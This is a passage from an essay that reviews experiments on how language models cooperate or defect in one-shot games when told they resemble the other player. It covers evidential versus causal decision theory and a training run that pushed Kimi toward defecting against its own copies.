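The concept predicted choices less well with three players. Each player could put 1 into a common pot, which grew by half and was then shared equally. A contributor loses 0.5 and gives each of the others 0.5. If each of them follows her with probability b, she expects to gain b − 0.5, so the threshold is again one half. But DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time at any score, and Claude never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates once the score reached 60%.

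Some games have no similarity equilibrium when players are moderately alike. In a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Suppose b, the chance that the other seller makes the same change, is 0.45. If both intend to charge 5, a seller who cuts her price to 4 expects 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 6 = 5.1, which is more than 5. Both therefore cut to 4, and then to 3 and 2 for the same reason. But once both intend to charge 2, a seller who switches to 5 expects 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 0 = 2.25, which is more than 2, so she raises her price again, and players who reason this way would never settle on one.

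### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score gives a player a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models' choices reflect this by telling the models where the score came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality questions, hard academic questions, everyday interests such as whether one would like to drive a bus, and questions about Newcomb's problem. For two other sources, the experimenters compared random coin tosses or die rolls generated for each agent.

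The models responded to the score in much the same way whatever its source, although the prompt encouraged them to consider whether the source was relevant. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when it measured only how well two sets of coin tosses or die rolls matched. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified these scores as noise, but at a score of 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds of the time.

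People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 study in which people were more willing to help a stranger who seemed to share their birthday. A model that cooperates because of matching coin tosses has applied EDT's arithmetic to a value of g it had no grounds for. It could still do well against an actual copy of itself, because the copy would respond to the meaningless score in the same way, but the score was not evidence that it was facing a copy.

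Other details that shouldn't matter also made a difference. When the prompt described the two players as "X% different" instead of similar, Claude defected every time, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. That may be rational, since a player who considered every score equally likely, and took the score as α, would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *More at Stake* (2026) finds that in repeated games, the scale of the payoffs changes how models respond to instructions. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated *less* when the prompt gave them a cooperative personality than when it gave them a selfish one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite.

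### Were the models as alike as they thought?

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five models and had them play one another. In some games, the score was how often the two models gave the same answers. In others, each model judged how similar they were by reading the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own answers.

With the standard payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the share of moves that were cooperative, so subtracting 1 from a published average gives the rate of cooperation.

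| Source of the questions | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb's problem | 43% | 55% |
| Hard academic questions | 2% | 62% |

The models often gave different answers to the academic questions, and when they saw a similarity score based on those answers, they almost always defected. When they judged similarity themselves, they rated one another as much more alike and cooperated most of the time. They relied heavily on the other model's explanations, and gave consistently lower ratings when they saw only its answers. They may have taken a clear style of reasoning, which many models share, as a sign that the other would reach the same conclusions.

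All the other scores were at least 62%, including those between GPT-5.4 mini and models that cooperated at scores that high. But GPT-5.4 mini had defected at every score in the earlier experiment. The highest cooperation rate in any version of the test was 80%, the rate expected if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated. Agreement on moral or personality questions was therefore poor evidence of whether another model would cooperate, and a model that relied on it could get a payoff of 0.

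Similarity in how models encode text may predict their behavior better in some games. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared how 23 models encode the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs play games, including each model with itself. Pairs that encoded texts more similarly did better at sharing money and at guessing each other's secret words. Correct guesses were about 66% higher in the most similar pairs than in the least similar. But these games reward players for understanding each other, and in most of them the players saw each other's earlier choices and reasoning, so success doesn't show that either player treated its own choice as evidence of the other's.

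Even two runs of the same model aren't quite the perfect twins of the thought experiment, because models usually generate text with some randomness. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its runs. If that rate were known, g would be zero. With a uniform prior over the rate, g would be one third, still too low to justify cooperating under the standard table. The six models that switched from always defecting to always cooperating are much closer to perfect twins. At most scores, nearly all their runs make the same choice, so g is close to 1 if that choice isn't known in advance.

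### A correlated stranger

A model might cooperate with its copies because it expects them to choose alike, or because it favours its own kind. Cuhel, Za and Panos separated these possibilities in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They found that the models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices would match theirs, so the apparent loyalty to copies came from the expected match.

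This is good evidence that models respond to correlation between the players, as the argument predicts. But the models could infer their correlation with these strangers from what they read, so the evidence doesn't show how much correlation a model would assume if it knew nothing about the other player. The models also differed a great deal from one another. Telling them to be "rational" made some more cooperative and others less, which is consistent with Howard's point that the word is undefined.

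Models can also infer from experience that another player is like them. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that planned ahead consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. To explain this, the paper proposes that an agent first infers from past behaviour that its partner acts as it does, then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as a sign that the partner will cooperate too. This explanation applies the theory of embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues published a year earlier.

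According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw either the full history of their games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same preset characters. With the first kind of history, cooperation could be ordinary reciprocity, since the partners have already dealt with each other. The second kind is a better test of the argument, because agents that have never met have nothing to reciprocate. But if both treated the same characters in the same way, each has reason to expect that the other will also choose as it does now. Both kinds of history tell the agent something about its particular partner, so it no longer relies on a prior alone.

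### Training a model to defect against itself

A model's reasoning about copies of itself also depends on its training. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself, with payoffs equivalent to the standard table. The model produced 16 separate answers to each problem. The researchers scored each answer by the average payoff it would have earned against the other 15, and the training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

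Suppose eight of the answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperating answer is paired with seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages 14/15, or about 0.93. A defecting answer is paired with eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 31/15, or about 2.07. Defecting scores above the group's average of 1.5, so training makes the model more likely to defect. The same happens with any other mixture, because a defecting answer scores about 1.13 more than a cooperating one in the same group. The model ends up always defecting and scoring 1, although it would have scored 2 by always cooperating.

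The grading holds the other answers fixed and compares how well each act did against them, as a CDT player does. It never compares a group in which everyone cooperated with one in which everyone defected. If all 16 answers are the same, none beats the average and the model learns nothing.

The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. When asked which theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to choose CDT. On 24 of 130 questions that separate the attitudes of CDT and EDT, it moved from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it moved the other way. It never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but it agreed in 18 of 20 answers afterwards.

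The setup was deliberately simple so that the effect would be easy to observe, and the researchers don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Other kinds of training can have the opposite result. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, 2026) reports that models learned to cooperate when they trained with varied partners, but these were repeated games, where a player's behaviour can affect how others treat her later.

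### Capable models tend to favour EDT

Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. Oesterheld and others first reported the trend in 2025, using a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which decision theory is correct, each chose FDT all 100 times.

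Tewolde also mentions research in which models optimised for reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. These findings are compatible, because better reasoning may help a follower of EDT or FDT see that defecting is right against an unconnected opponent but not against a copy. Gemini behaved much like this when it reasoned for longer, defecting below the threshold and cooperating above it.

The trend seems to give only weak support to premise 5, even if better reasoners are more likely to be right. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so when many of them favour the same theory, their answers are not independent evidence for it. Kimi also moved towards CDT after training that rewarded defection but gave it no new argument about decision theory. Other rewards could presumably have moved it the other way.

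Behaviour bears more directly on premises 2 and 3. It would help a player about to face one of these models to know whether it responds to similarity, how it interprets a score, and how often two of its runs agree. Cuhel and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new situations after observing it in only five to ten others. But such forecasts may not last. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that simple experiments on current models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

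Even a perfect forecast of the other player's move would not make a CDT player cooperate. If she learned that a model cooperates with anyone who resembles it, and that she resembles it closely, she would expect it to cooperate and would defect to get a payoff of 3.
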